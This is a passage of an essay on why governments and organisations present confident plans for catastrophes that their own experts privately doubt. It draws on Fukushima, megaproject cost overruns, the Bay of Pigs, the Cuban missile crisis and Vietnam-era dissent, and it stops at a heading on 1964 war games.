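# Why governments and organisations adopt confident plans that their own experts doubt when facing catastrophe

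## Stated confidence, private doubt and why the difference matters

Governments and organisations that face a possible catastrophe usually adopt a plan and present it as likely to work. The people who know the plan best sometimes privately consider it much less likely to succeed. Historians, psychologists, sociologists and economists have studied this difference in wars, epidemics, industrial accidents, missile defence and climate policy, and the same question now arises about the safety plans of companies building advanced artificial intelligence.

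An insider here is someone whose work gives them direct knowledge of whether a plan is likely to succeed, such as an engineer on the programme or an analyst who reads the raw intelligence. Stated confidence is the chance of success that a plan's public or official presentation implies. A private estimate is the chance an insider would give if nothing depended on the answer. The pattern appears when stated confidence is well above many insiders' private estimates. It is most likely with unprecedented threats, which have few or no past cases from which to calculate how often a response works.

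Few plans include a probability of success, so readers usually have to infer how confident the planners claimed to be. When Eurotunnel, the company that operates the tunnel under the English Channel, sold shares to the public in 1987, it told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, implying that a larger overrun was unlikely. The actual cost was double the forecast, according to Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*.

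Private estimates are harder to pin down, since most people do not have a percentage in mind. Decision theorists use a thought experiment to find one. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, give the standard version, which uses the fall of a foreign leader but works equally well for a plan. An insider chooses between two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if the plan succeeds, and the second if somebody draws a red marble from an urn holding 30 red and 70 black. If she prefers the urn, she puts the plan's chance at 30% or less. The questioner then changes the mix until she no longer cares which bet she gets, and the share of red marbles at that point is her estimate.

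The figure describes her belief, which may be wrong. People close to a project tend to be too optimistic. In one experiment that Flyvbjerg and colleagues recount, students took 55 days on average to finish a thesis, 22 days longer than their own "realistic" predictions. This tendency is a reason to take an insider's doubt seriously.

### Four explanations that look alike

When a government or organisation confidently announces a plan that its own experts privately doubt, outsiders see much the same thing whether its leaders were deceiving the public, honestly disagreed with the experts, never heard the doubts, or knowingly took a gamble.

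Deception is the simplest explanation for a gap between stated confidence and private doubt. The Sydney Opera House began with a published budget of seven million Australian dollars and opened in 1973 at a cost of 102 million. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call the first figure a political budget that Joe Cahill, the Premier of New South Wales, used to win approval and start building before an election. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, later said the published figure was an eighth of the real budget. Incentives seem to matter a good deal. In a study of 234 rail and road projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" appeared as a main cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Rail projects typically compete for limited national funding, while road funds tend to arrive as block grants.

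Honest disagreement can produce the same appearance. In spring 2011 American intelligence officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser relay the estimates that President Obama reportedly heard: 95% from the leader of the CIA team, 60% from the agency's deputy director of intelligence, about 80% from most of the others, and 40 or even 30% from a few. If the team leader had briefed the press, he could have sounded nearly certain in good faith, though several colleagues would have thought him far too confident. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a decision-maker facing such a spread should still act on a single number. If 40% and 80% are equally plausible, that number is 60%, as it would be for a gambler who had to draw from one of two urns without knowing which was which. In an interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman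 suggested that the briefing also report the spread. It would give 65% as the group's figure, add that personal estimates ran from 40 to 95%, and then explain how much the figure might change.

Experts' doubts also fail to reach the top of an organisation. "You will often as a planner know the real costs," an interviewee told Flyvbjerg's research team in a study of British transport projects. The interviewee said it was hard to tell this to politicians who knew that high costs reduced their chance of national funding. The minister at the top may therefore sincerely believe the figure he announces. Economists have since modelled why the people below him keep quiet.

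Information can also fail to pass between parts of an organisation, so that each knows something about a danger but nobody sees all of it. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which a tsunami wrecked in March 2011. In a review of its own conduct, TEPCO (2012) reported that its tsunami assessor had thought the design estimate of 5.7 metres generous, because the highest wave on record was 3.1 metres. The assessor did not realise that a wave higher than the site would lead straight to a severe accident. The equipment manager took the 5.7 metres as given, and the risk committee discussed tsunamis only as a licensing problem.

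Leaders also knowingly choose long shots when they have no better option. Obama reportedly put the odds that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound at about fifty-fifty, and he ordered the raid. Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, disputes that this was an estimate and thinks Obama meant that he had to decide without knowing. On either reading, Obama understood that bin Laden might not be there.

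Real cases mix these explanations. Flyvbjerg and colleagues, who compare deception with sincere over-optimism, concede that the two are often hard to tell apart. Bad luck is another possible explanation, since a plan with a true 90% chance of success still fails one time in ten, so failure alone is not evidence of hidden doubt. The explanations differ in who held which estimate, and when. In a deception, the announcer himself holds the low estimate. If doubt was lost on the way up, the announcer is sincere and the low estimates are held by people several levels below him. In an honest disagreement, some well-placed insiders share his optimism. In a knowing gamble, the leaders considered the low estimate in their own deliberations, whatever they told the public afterwards.

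### Why hiding the odds does harm even when the plan is right

It can be sensible to adopt a plan that will probably fail. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and the only available plan has a 20% chance of preventing it. Leaders are right to adopt the plan if it costs less than 200 units.

Suppose leaders can also buy a backup for 100 units, which would avert the loss in 40% of the cases where the main plan fails. If p is the chance that the main plan works, the backup is worth (1 − p) × 0.4 × 1,000 units, so it is worth buying only if p is below 75%. Leaders who believe the main plan works 90% of the time value the backup at 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 units and refuse it. Leaders who believe it works 20% of the time value the backup at 0.8 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 320 units and should buy it.

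Suppose insiders correctly believe the main plan has a 20% chance of working, but leaders have been told 90%. The expected loss is 800 units without the backup and 580 with it, including the backup's price. Concealing the doubt therefore adds 220 units to the expected loss, even though the main plan was still the right choice. The opposite mistake, buying the backup when the main plan has a 90% chance of working, adds only 60. A gap between stated confidence and private estimates may also do no damage. For example, 95% in public and 80% in private lead to the same decision because both are above 75%.

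The calculation counts a loss of 1,000 as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 100. People who insure their houses give large losses more weight than that, and a government facing ruin should too, so the backup is worth buying even when the odds are somewhat better than 75%. Charles Manski, an economist who has long studied policy under uncertainty, makes a related proposal in Northwestern University's *US climate policy should be thought of more like insurance* (2026). He suggests treating climate policy as an investment over time that limits the harm from catastrophic events, instead of waiting for one camp's firm predictions to win.

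Leaders don't always have to act immediately. They can agree in advance on a trigger, an observable event that will start, stop or change a plan. To do this they need to know how quickly the odds could change, which is why Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to report how far an estimate might shift as new information comes in.

A respectable argument for silence is that admitting doubt weakens the main plan. A vaccination campaign needs people to turn up, and a military threat works only if the enemy believes it. In the example, if the private estimate of success is 20% and candour ruins the main plan completely, the backup alone leaves an expected loss of 700. That is still better than the 800 expected from concealing the odds and buying no backup. The case for silence is stronger when the private estimate is 50%, because concealment then leaves an expected loss of 500, and candour does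 better only if the main plan keeps at least a one-in-three chance of success. The argument is therefore weakest when the odds are low, which is when officials are most tempted to hide them. This comparison doesn't apply if leaders know the true odds and quietly buy the backup anyway, but households, legislatures and allied governments would still base their own preparations on a false figure.

At Fukushima, adding backup safety measures would itself have revealed the doubts of the plant's operator, TEPCO. The company finished a set of severe-accident measures in 2002 and took no more. In its review, TEPCO said this was partly because it worried that new measures would suggest to neighbouring communities that the existing plants had a safety problem, and partly because of a "latent fear" that the plants would have to shut until the measures were in place. It had also feared that publishing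 its tsunami risk studies would bring an immediate shutdown. Yukiya Amano, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, described a widespread assumption in Japan that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable". Operators accepted this assumption, neither regulators nor the government challenged it, and the country was not sufficiently prepared.

How much TEPCO's managers knew is less clear. DW's *Fukushima report faults TEPCO* reported that the company had been aware its defences were insufficient. That goes further than the company's account, in which a tsunami assessor believed he had a wide margin, and the review labelled its list of causes as subject to further analysis. Some parts of the company probably feared disclosure while others were sincerely complacent.

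### Why unprecedented threats make the pattern likelier

Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish risk, where anyone can check the odds, as at a roulette table, from uncertainty, where the probabilities are ambiguous. Nearly everything that intelligence analysts handle is uncertain in this sense, and an unprecedented threat is an extreme case. It has no base rate, meaning no record of how often similar plans worked in similar cases, so nobody can check an official's claim of 90% against past results. TEPCO had a few centuries of tsunami records and about a thousand years of geological evidence, too little to predict the size of the worst wave, and it took the absence of watermarks as a sign that no massive wave would come. Experts' estimates of such dangers can vary widely. In 1976, specialists' private guesses of the chance of a swine flu epidemic ranged from 2 to 20 per cent.

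Feedback matters as much as incentives. Flyvbjerg and colleagues sort forecasts by whether the forecaster gains from biasing the forecast and whether they get quick, clear results to learn from. Weather forecasts do well on both counts, while forecasts for one-off concert halls do badly. The same companies build routine and pioneering chemical plants under similar incentives, but their forecasts for the routine plants are more accurate. When the RAND Corporation examined 44 pioneering plants, construction had cost over twice the initial estimates, and a year after start-up about half were producing less than 75% of their intended output.

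When a plan can be tried only once, even success reveals little about how good its odds were. Success is only a third more likely for a plan with an 80% chance of working than for one with a 60% chance, so a single good result hardly distinguishes the two, and there may never be a record showing that an official overstated the odds. A deadline leaves less time to collect dissenting estimates. It also makes objecting harder, because an insider who attacks the plan a week before the decision will be asked what she would do instead.

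All of this removes the checks on exaggeration, though it doesn't create the motive for it. Manski, in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, examines the incentives that tempt economists and other researchers to report exact predictions when their evidence supports only a range. Those incentives exist even when the subject is well measured, but there is less to restrain them when the threat is unprecedented.

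### How private estimates become known

Outsiders learn about private doubt from memos written at the time, anonymous surveys, resignations and later interviews. No experiment has compared how reliable these sources are, but a reasonable ranking would be based on when the person committed to an estimate and what they risked by being honest.

The best evidence is a number written down before the outcome, because later events cannot alter it, but such numbers are scarce. In a chapter on hindsight for its analysts, the CIA (1999) noted that its estimates rarely used numerical probabilities and often concerned events that nobody could clearly say had or hadn't happened, so analysts could seldom check their memories against the file. Memos are imperfect evidence too. Officials write them for a reader, sometimes to win an argument and sometimes to have a warning on file in case things go wrong,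 and people later leak only the memos that proved right.

An anonymous survey taken before the outcome is known removes much of the penalty for candour and can reach people who would never write a memo. However, the respondents may not be true insiders, and discontented people may be more likely to answer. A resignation is good evidence that someone's doubt was sincere, because they gave up a salary and a say in decisions. But it shows little about how large the doubt was or how many people shared it, because colleagues with the same estimate may have stayed.

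Interviews and memoirs are the least reliable evidence of how strongly someone doubted a plan, though they are often the only source for why that person stayed silent. They are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one had expected it more strongly than one did. For *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visit to China and fifteen of his visit to the Soviet Union. Later, without warning, they asked the same students to recall their estimates. For events the students believed had happened, 67% of them mostly remembered figures higher than their real ones after two weeks. After three to six months the share was 84%, though the difference between the two falls just short of the usual threshold of statistical significance. The bias was much weaker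 for events they believed had not happened, with only 57% showing it.

Experts seem to have the same trouble as students. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* reports that the psychologist Philip Tetlock found political experts routinely misremembered the probabilities they had given. The CIA chapter reports a small test on intelligence analysts, with results that leaned the same way but were not clear-cut. Warnings do not help much. When researchers told one group about the bias and instructed them to correct for it, the group could not.

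A witness's certainty is not a safe guide either. In the experiment behind *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, the distortion was largest among people who said they remembered their earlier answers exactly, at about 25 percentage points, compared with 11 for those who only recognised the scenario. Such witnesses are not necessarily lying to look wise, as *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?* describes the evidence for self-serving motives behind the bias as generally weak. Different measures of the bias can also move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's recalled expectations shifted towards the outcome, while their ratings of how foreseeable it had been fell.

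Histories of failed plans probably overstate private doubt. After a disaster, people remember more doubt than they had, which makes the gap between stated confidence and private estimates look wider than it was. After a success, doubters may forget that they doubted, and fewer historians ask them. An interviewer does better to ask what people did at the time than what percentages they had in mind. Other people and documents can confirm which meeting someone objected in, whom they told and what they proposed instead.

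## Cuba, 1961–1962: a doubtful invasion approved, a doubtful air strike refused

The CIA recruited and trained about 1,400 Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro, and on 17 April 1961 they landed at the Bay of Pigs on Cuba's southern coast. Castro's forces defeated them within three days, killing more than a hundred and capturing about 1,200. President John F. Kennedy, who had been in office for twelve weeks, had approved the landing although several officials thought it would probably fail or do more harm than good. Many of their memos survive, so historians can compare their doubts at the time with what they remembered later.

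### How "fair chance" reached the president

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, reviewed the CIA's plan in early February. The *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, published by the State Department, concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the review, later told the historian Peter Wyden that the Chiefs had put the odds of success at about three in ten. He had meant "a fair chance" as a warning and still regretted not insisting on a figure.

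*War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) shows how differently other people read those words. Soon after the invasion, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said he had known the Chiefs thought the plan unlikely to work but had believed there would be no better opportunity to remove Castro. The plan's supporters quoted "fair chance" in its favour. Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the invasion, and afterwards wondered why nobody had warned him that it might fail.

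Gray's figure needs some caution because he gave it about fifteen years after the defeat. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* repeats a version in which he had 25% in mind. Friedman writes elsewhere that the Chiefs agreed among themselves on about 30%, but this is hard to reconcile with what David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, said in May 1961. When investigators asked how he had understood "fair chance", Shoup replied that "the plan they had should have accomplished the mission".

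A State Department memo contains a better-dated estimate. On 31 March, Bowles (1961), in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Bowles)*, told his superior, Dean Rusk, that he found the plan "profoundly disturbing" and that the people most familiar with the operation seemed to give it no more than one chance in three. So some insiders put the odds close to Gray's estimate before the landing. Kennedy never saw the memo, according to Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, in the Baltimore Sun's *Kennedy View on Cuba Aired* (1965).

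The Chiefs' full review contained plenty of warnings. Castro had an army of 32,000, including police, and at least 200,000 militia. The exiles had 826 ground troops at that stage, only 18 of them assigned to logistics, and had not practised landing from the sea. The Chiefs expected supplies to run short against "moderate, determined resistance". They were relying on second- and third-hand reports of how well the exiles could fight. They thought the Cuban army could eventually crush the beachhead unless there was a popular uprising or the exiles received substantial reinforcements.

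These conditions make even Gray's number ambiguous, because 30% may be the chance of success only if an uprising occurred. In the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, the "fair chance" depends on significant local support appearing within two days. If the chance of an uprising was 50%, and the landing was sure to fail without one, the overall chance of success would be 15%. The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, later found that the agency had "no intelligence evidence" that significant numbers of Cubans would join the invaders, according to the National Security Archive (2026).

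The CIA's officials sounded much more confident. At a briefing in January, they rated the likelihood of holding the landing area long enough to install a provisional government as "very high", according to a chronology reproduced by the A-Mark Foundation. Richard Bissell, who ran the operation, later told Kennedy that the exiles had "a good chance" of overthrowing Castro, according to the same chronology. Allen Dulles, the agency's director, assured him that the prospects were better than those for the CIA's successful coup in Guatemala in 1954.

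The Chiefs had assessed a landing near Trinidad, a town close to the Escambray Mountains. Kennedy thought that site "too spectacular", so the CIA moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs. On 15 March the Chiefs told McNamara in writing that this was the best of three alternatives but less likely to succeed than Trinidad. Kennedy's aides disagreed about whether he learned this. As TIME's *Bay of Pigs Revisited* recounted in 1965, Theodore Sorensen wrote that the Chiefs never told Kennedy or McNamara of their preference, while Schlesinger recalled that they had mentioned it "softly".

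Moving the landing site also took away the invaders' fallback. According to the A-Mark chronology, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had told Kennedy in February that the CIA and the Defense Department expected the invaders, at worst, to escape into the mountains. From the Bay of Pigs, the mountains were 80 miles away through swamps and Castro's troops. Sorensen wrote that Kennedy did not realise this. Kennedy accepted the gamble partly because he thought failure would do little harm, which was no longer true after the change of site.

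Kennedy's wish to be able to deny American involvement weakened the operation further. On 7 April General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, ordered the destroyers escorting the exiles to stay at least 20 miles from the landing area (Lemnitzer, 1961, *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Lemnitzer)*). Kennedy then cancelled a second air strike on Castro's airfields, due on the morning of the landing. Bissell argued in 1965 that heavier bombing would have given the exiles "a damned good chance". Schlesinger thought the second strike might have prolonged their stand from three days to ten. Bissell could fairly say that Kennedy never tried the plan the Chiefs had assessed, but even that plan depended on an uprising.

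### What Schlesinger wrote and what he said

Schlesinger is the best-known doubter who kept quiet in meetings. His memos show that he opposed the invasion, but with less certainty than he later remembered. In February, in *Memorandum From the Presidentʼs Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy*, he warned of protests across the world but conceded that the "drastic decision may have to be made". He also suggested luring Castro into attacking Haiti first. On 5 April he wrote that he was against the landing, but that its risks only "slightly outweigh" those of abandoning it. Five days later he was advising Kennedy on the cover story and recommending that subordinates tell any necessary lies. By 1965 he was saying that he had thought the plan a "terrible idea" all along.

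Kennedy asked Schlesinger for his opinion after a meeting on 4 April, and Schlesinger apologised the next day for not giving "a properly ordered answer". Gray's notes of that meeting, written up in May, show Senator William Fulbright speaking against the plan, Rusk opposing it and McNamara approving of it, but do not mention Schlesinger. In his memoir, Schlesinger blamed himself for his silence in such meetings, although he believed objecting would only have earned him "a name as a nuisance". His reasoning was close to what James Thomson later called the effectiveness trap, in which people stay silent to keep their influence for later.

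Kennedy had therefore asked for objections and heard some. According to the A-Mark chronology, he told Bundy in early February that he wanted to know about any differences between the agencies. The objections he heard were mostly political, about whether the world would blame the United States and whether America could justify attacking a small country. The low estimate of military success reached him only as "fair chance". Schlesinger did doubt that one landing could topple Castro, but he was a historian contradicting generals. Kennedy later admitted that he had assumed "the military and intelligence people have some secret skill not available to ordinary mortals".

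### Putting numbers on words

The CIA had run into the problem of vague wording ten years earlier. In 1951 its analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials responsible for the estimate, told a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65%. The official was startled because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

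In his essay *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed giving such terms fixed numerical meanings. Some colleagues resisted, and he called them "poets". Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for American intelligence analysis, has included a similar scale since 2015.

| Kent's term (1964) | Chance | Directive 203 term (2015) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
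| | | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| | | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

Neither scale includes "fair chance". If Gray had used either one to express the three-in-ten odds he had in mind, he would have had to write that the plan would probably not succeed.

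Experiments confirm that readers need this help. When the forecasting company Good Judgment asked people at a workshop what "fair chance" meant, their answers ranged from 15 to 75%, with a median of 60%, so Kennedy's reading was common. In a study reproduced in Richards Heuer's CIA training book, 23 NATO officers, all used to reading intelligence reports, also put widely different percentages on the same expressions.

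Publishing a scale helps little if readers have to look it up. Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the Directive 203 terms on 924 people. With no guidance, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. A table they could open, or a box that appeared under the cursor, hardly helped. When the range stood in brackets beside the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", the match rose to 66%.

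A scale is also useless if somebody removes the qualifying words before publication. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons and, within days, published an unclassified version. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compared the two. The classified text introduced many claims with "we judge" or "we assess". The published version dropped these phrases and so presented analysts' opinions as facts. It also omitted an admission that the agencies lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes, and a dissent from Air Force intelligence about the purpose of Iraq's drones. The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

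The classified version was also overconfident. In a passage from *Superforecasting* reproduced by Econlib (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner point out that it used flat statements such as "Baghdad has" where it might have given a 60 or 70% chance. Members of Congress who wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt before supporting an invasion might have balked at those odds. Because much of the doubt was missing from the secret estimate too, restoring the caveats would have corrected only part of the error.

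Stating a belief as a number makes it clearer but not more accurate. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected over 60,000 judgments from 1,894 national security officials. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have done better by being less certain about every judgment. They showed similar biases whether they answered in words or numbers. Two minutes of training reduced the overconfidence significantly. A team working for months on an estimate may do better than these quick survey answers, but a government that asks its experts for percentages and does nothing more should expect many to be too extreme.

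Some leaders dislike probabilities expressed as numbers. Obama later complained that his advisers' percentages in the Abbottabad debate had "disguised uncertainty". But if Kennedy's advisers had given him a number in 1961, he would at least have known that there was something to discuss.

### Groupthink and its critics

The psychologist Irving Janis attributed the Bay of Pigs decision to groupthink among Kennedy's advisers, meaning a close group's tendency to value agreement over testing its decision. The idea came to him while he was reading Schlesinger's chapters on the invasion, according to a passage quoted by EBSCO. In *Group think* (1971), Janis noted that the men involved were among the most talented in American government, so stupidity could not explain the decision.

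In Janis's theory, the main condition for groupthink is cohesion, which means that members value belonging to the group and want to stay in it. Groupthink becomes more likely if the group is isolated from outsiders, its members have similar backgrounds, its leader pushes a favourite option and it has no set method for comparing alternatives. Stress also makes it more likely, especially when nobody expects to find a better option than the leader's.

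Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, explain away warnings and think of their opponents as weak or stupid. They keep their doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some become "mindguards", who shield the leader from unwelcome information. He predicted that such a group would consider few options, neglect the risks of the one it prefers, use expert advice selectively and make no proper plan for failure.

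Much of this fits the Bay of Pigs. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took Schlesinger aside at a party, said the president had made up his mind, and told him not to push his objections any further. Rusk kept Bowles's memo from the president. But Janis built his theory partly on this case, using the memoir of Schlesinger, who was ashamed of his own silence, so the case cannot also test the theory. The idea still gained popularity quickly, according to The Psychologist, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry was diagnosing groupthink as recently as 2024.

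Independent tests have supported Janis's claims about leadership and procedure better than his claim about cohesion. In a lab experiment, Matie Flowers (1977) gave small teams a problem to discuss and trained their leaders either to invite other views or to promote their own. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members were friends or strangers made no significant difference. For *Assessing Political Group Dynamics* (1992), Tetlock and colleagues had raters assess historical accounts of decisions, including those Janis had studied. Faults in a group's structure and procedure predicted the symptoms of groupthink, while cohesion and stress did not.

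Roderick Kramer (1998) raised another objection in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, using declassified records to argue that Kennedy's political calculations explained more than group cohesion did. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) proposes a different group process, a "runaway norm" that escalated among the advisers. Kramer's account fits the political pressure on Kennedy, who had inherited an armed force that was hard to disband. The plan's supporters warned that if he disbanded it, the exiles would spread out across Latin America saying that the United States had lost its nerve, and he would look softer on communism than the Republicans.

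Kennedy's advisers were not an especially close group. He later said of Dulles, "I can't estimate his meaning when he tells me things", because the two had never worked together. Two men had opposed the plan in front of the others on 4 April.

Politics explains why Kennedy wanted an invasion small enough to deny. It is less useful for explaining why he misjudged its chances, since a president worried about looking weak has good reason to avoid a public defeat. The misunderstood estimate explains the misjudgment, but there is reason for some caution about this account too, because it suited Kennedy's circle to blame bad advice. In 1962 Kennedy refused a writer access to the files, telling Sorensen that "we want to tell that story ourselves".

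### The missile crisis of October 1962

Eighteen months later many of the same men faced a much more dangerous decision about Cuba. On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction on the island. He assembled a group of advisers, soon known as ExComm, most of whom at first favoured an air strike.

This time they followed a very different procedure. They split into teams that wrote out the cases for a strike and for a naval blockade, then criticised each other's drafts. Kennedy stayed away from some of the meetings so that people would talk more freely. Janis treated this as his main example of a cohesive group that avoided groupthink. The episode fits the later finding that procedure matters more than cohesion.

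On 21 October Kennedy questioned General Walter Sweeney, whose Tactical Air Command would have carried out the strike. According to McNamara's notes, Sweeney was certain that it would be "successful", but said that even under the best conditions it was unlikely to destroy all the known missiles. General Maxwell Taylor, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the most they could offer was to destroy 90% of them. Both officers and McNamara expected that further strikes would follow and lead to an invasion.

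Kennedy could now see that a "successful" strike might destroy 90% of its targets and still leave a missile that could destroy an American city. If each of 30 known missiles had an independent 90% chance of being hit, the chance of hitting all 30 would be about 4%, and on average three would survive. Taylor's word "known" was a second warning, since pilots could not bomb missiles that nobody had found.

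Sweeney's answer probably did more to confirm Kennedy's choice than to cause it. Kennedy had leaned towards a blockade the day before, and he announced it on 22 October. He also ordered the Air Force to be ready to strike from that morning, which kept the doubtful air strike available in case the blockade failed.

Advisers on both sides also argued from history. Robert Kennedy and George Ball, Rusk's deputy, argued against a surprise air strike by comparing it to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, argued for a strike, telling the president that a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich in 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

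Each comparison rested on a real similarity. An unannounced strike by a great power on a small country would have resembled Pearl Harbor, and Douglas Dillon, the Treasury secretary, later said that Robert Kennedy's argument had changed his mind. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought the comparison false because President Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting such missiles in Cuba. Munich was a reminder that an aggressor who meets no resistance may demand more. But a blockade was a form of resistance, and Hitler had no nuclear weapons to answer a strike with. Yuen Foong Khong later developed a theory of how leaders use such analogies to judge both the stakes and the likely success of their options. Neither comparison offered evidence about the chance of destroying the missiles.

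The CIA thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were over 40,000. They had nearly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons, some meant for use against an invasion force. American officials learned of most of these weapons only decades later. Whether the Soviet commander would have fired them without Moscow's permission is still disputed. American photo interpreters never found more than 33 of the 42 medium-range missiles, so even a strike that destroyed 90% of those 33 would have left about twelve missiles in Cuba.

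The blockade also carried dangers that Kennedy did not know about. On 27 October, American crews dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The peaceful outcome is therefore weak evidence that a blockade was a safe choice. Kennedy had much better evidence, before he decided, that an air strike would probably leave some missiles intact.

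On 28 October Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced that he would remove the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba. He had also privately promised, through his brother Robert, to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's officials denied the Turkey deal for years, and Sorensen admitted in 1989 that he had edited the explicit deal out of Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis. Most Americans, including many officials, were left believing that firmness had worked and that Kennedy had compromised far less than he had.

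## Vietnam, 1964–1968: why officials with doubts stayed silent

In 1965 South Vietnam's government was losing a war against communist guerrillas, the Viet Cong, and the North Vietnamese army that backed them. President Lyndon Johnson began bombing North Vietnam that year and sent American combat troops to the South. The war killed more than 58,000 Americans and an estimated three million Vietnamese before the communists won in 1975. Officials who doubted the war had years in which to object, whereas Kennedy's advisers had debated the Bay of Pigs landing for less than three months. Most of the officials with doubts about Vietnam objected quietly or not at all.

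*How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) is an insider's explanation by James Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. He published the essay during the war, so it is less exposed to hindsight than later memoirs. But he had spent only three days in Saigon, and by 1968 he already thought the war "probably unwinnable".

### How doubters lost their influence

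Few people at the State Department knew Vietnam well. Since 1954 the Saigon embassy had relied largely on French speakers with European experience, who could talk to the urban elite but not to peasants. Diplomats also remembered that Senate committees had pilloried colleagues whose frank reports from China in the 1940s criticised the Nationalists, who lost to the communists. That memory discouraged candid reports on the strength of the Viet Cong, and the American ambassador, Frederick Nolting, refused to approve such cables.

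Specialists lost access as Vietnam became more important. Cabinet secretaries and presidential assistants took over the sensitive decisions. They skimmed briefing papers in the back seats of their limousines, and in a crisis they thought these papers too secret for the specialists to check. They also replaced pessimistic experts with what Thomson calls "can-do guys", who were loyal and energetic but knew less about the country. One of these men, who in early 1965 had advised Thomson to "steer clear of the whole Vietnam mess", was in Vietnam by 1968 under orders to solve it.

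Doubts also disappeared when officials revised each other's drafts. In late 1962 CIA analysts drafted an estimate of South Vietnam's prospects that listed the country's "very great weaknesses", including poor morale and communist infiltration of the army. Harold Ford, who served on the agency's estimates staff, recounts in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that John McCone, the CIA's director, sent the draft back and told the analysts to consult people who "really know the Vietnam scene". McCone may well have wanted better-informed advice, but the people he named were running the policy they were being asked to assess, and they were optimistic. The final version, in April 1963, included the claim that "communist progress has been blunted". Less than four weeks later, riots in the city of Hue began a crisis that ended with the murder of South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem. McCone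 later regretted his part in the estimate.

According to *Unpopular Pessimism* (Ford, 2024), some people in the CIA's operational offices enthusiastically shared the White House's official views, while others were "remarkably caustic".

The effectiveness trap kept even officials with access quiet. An official's standing depends on a reputation for effectiveness, which he damages by opposing settled policy, so he gives way on one issue to keep his influence for a later one. That can be sensible once, but the same reasoning applies to each later decision, and an official who always follows it never uses the influence he has saved. Resigning looked even worse, because an American cabinet member has no seat in the legislature to fall back on. Thomson conceded that an official who stays may prevent a few bad things.

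Officials who did speak up were often treated kindly, in a process Thomson calls the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become their devil's advocate and asked for his case from time to time as the war escalated. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, and the others felt they had given him a full hearing. Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson's superior called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson admitted that this gave him a sense of dignity and acceptance.

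The White House also used doubters to defend the war in public, because they were good at talking to other doubters. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his time drafting replies to critics and meeting delegations of Quakers, academics and housewives. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

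### The war games of 1964

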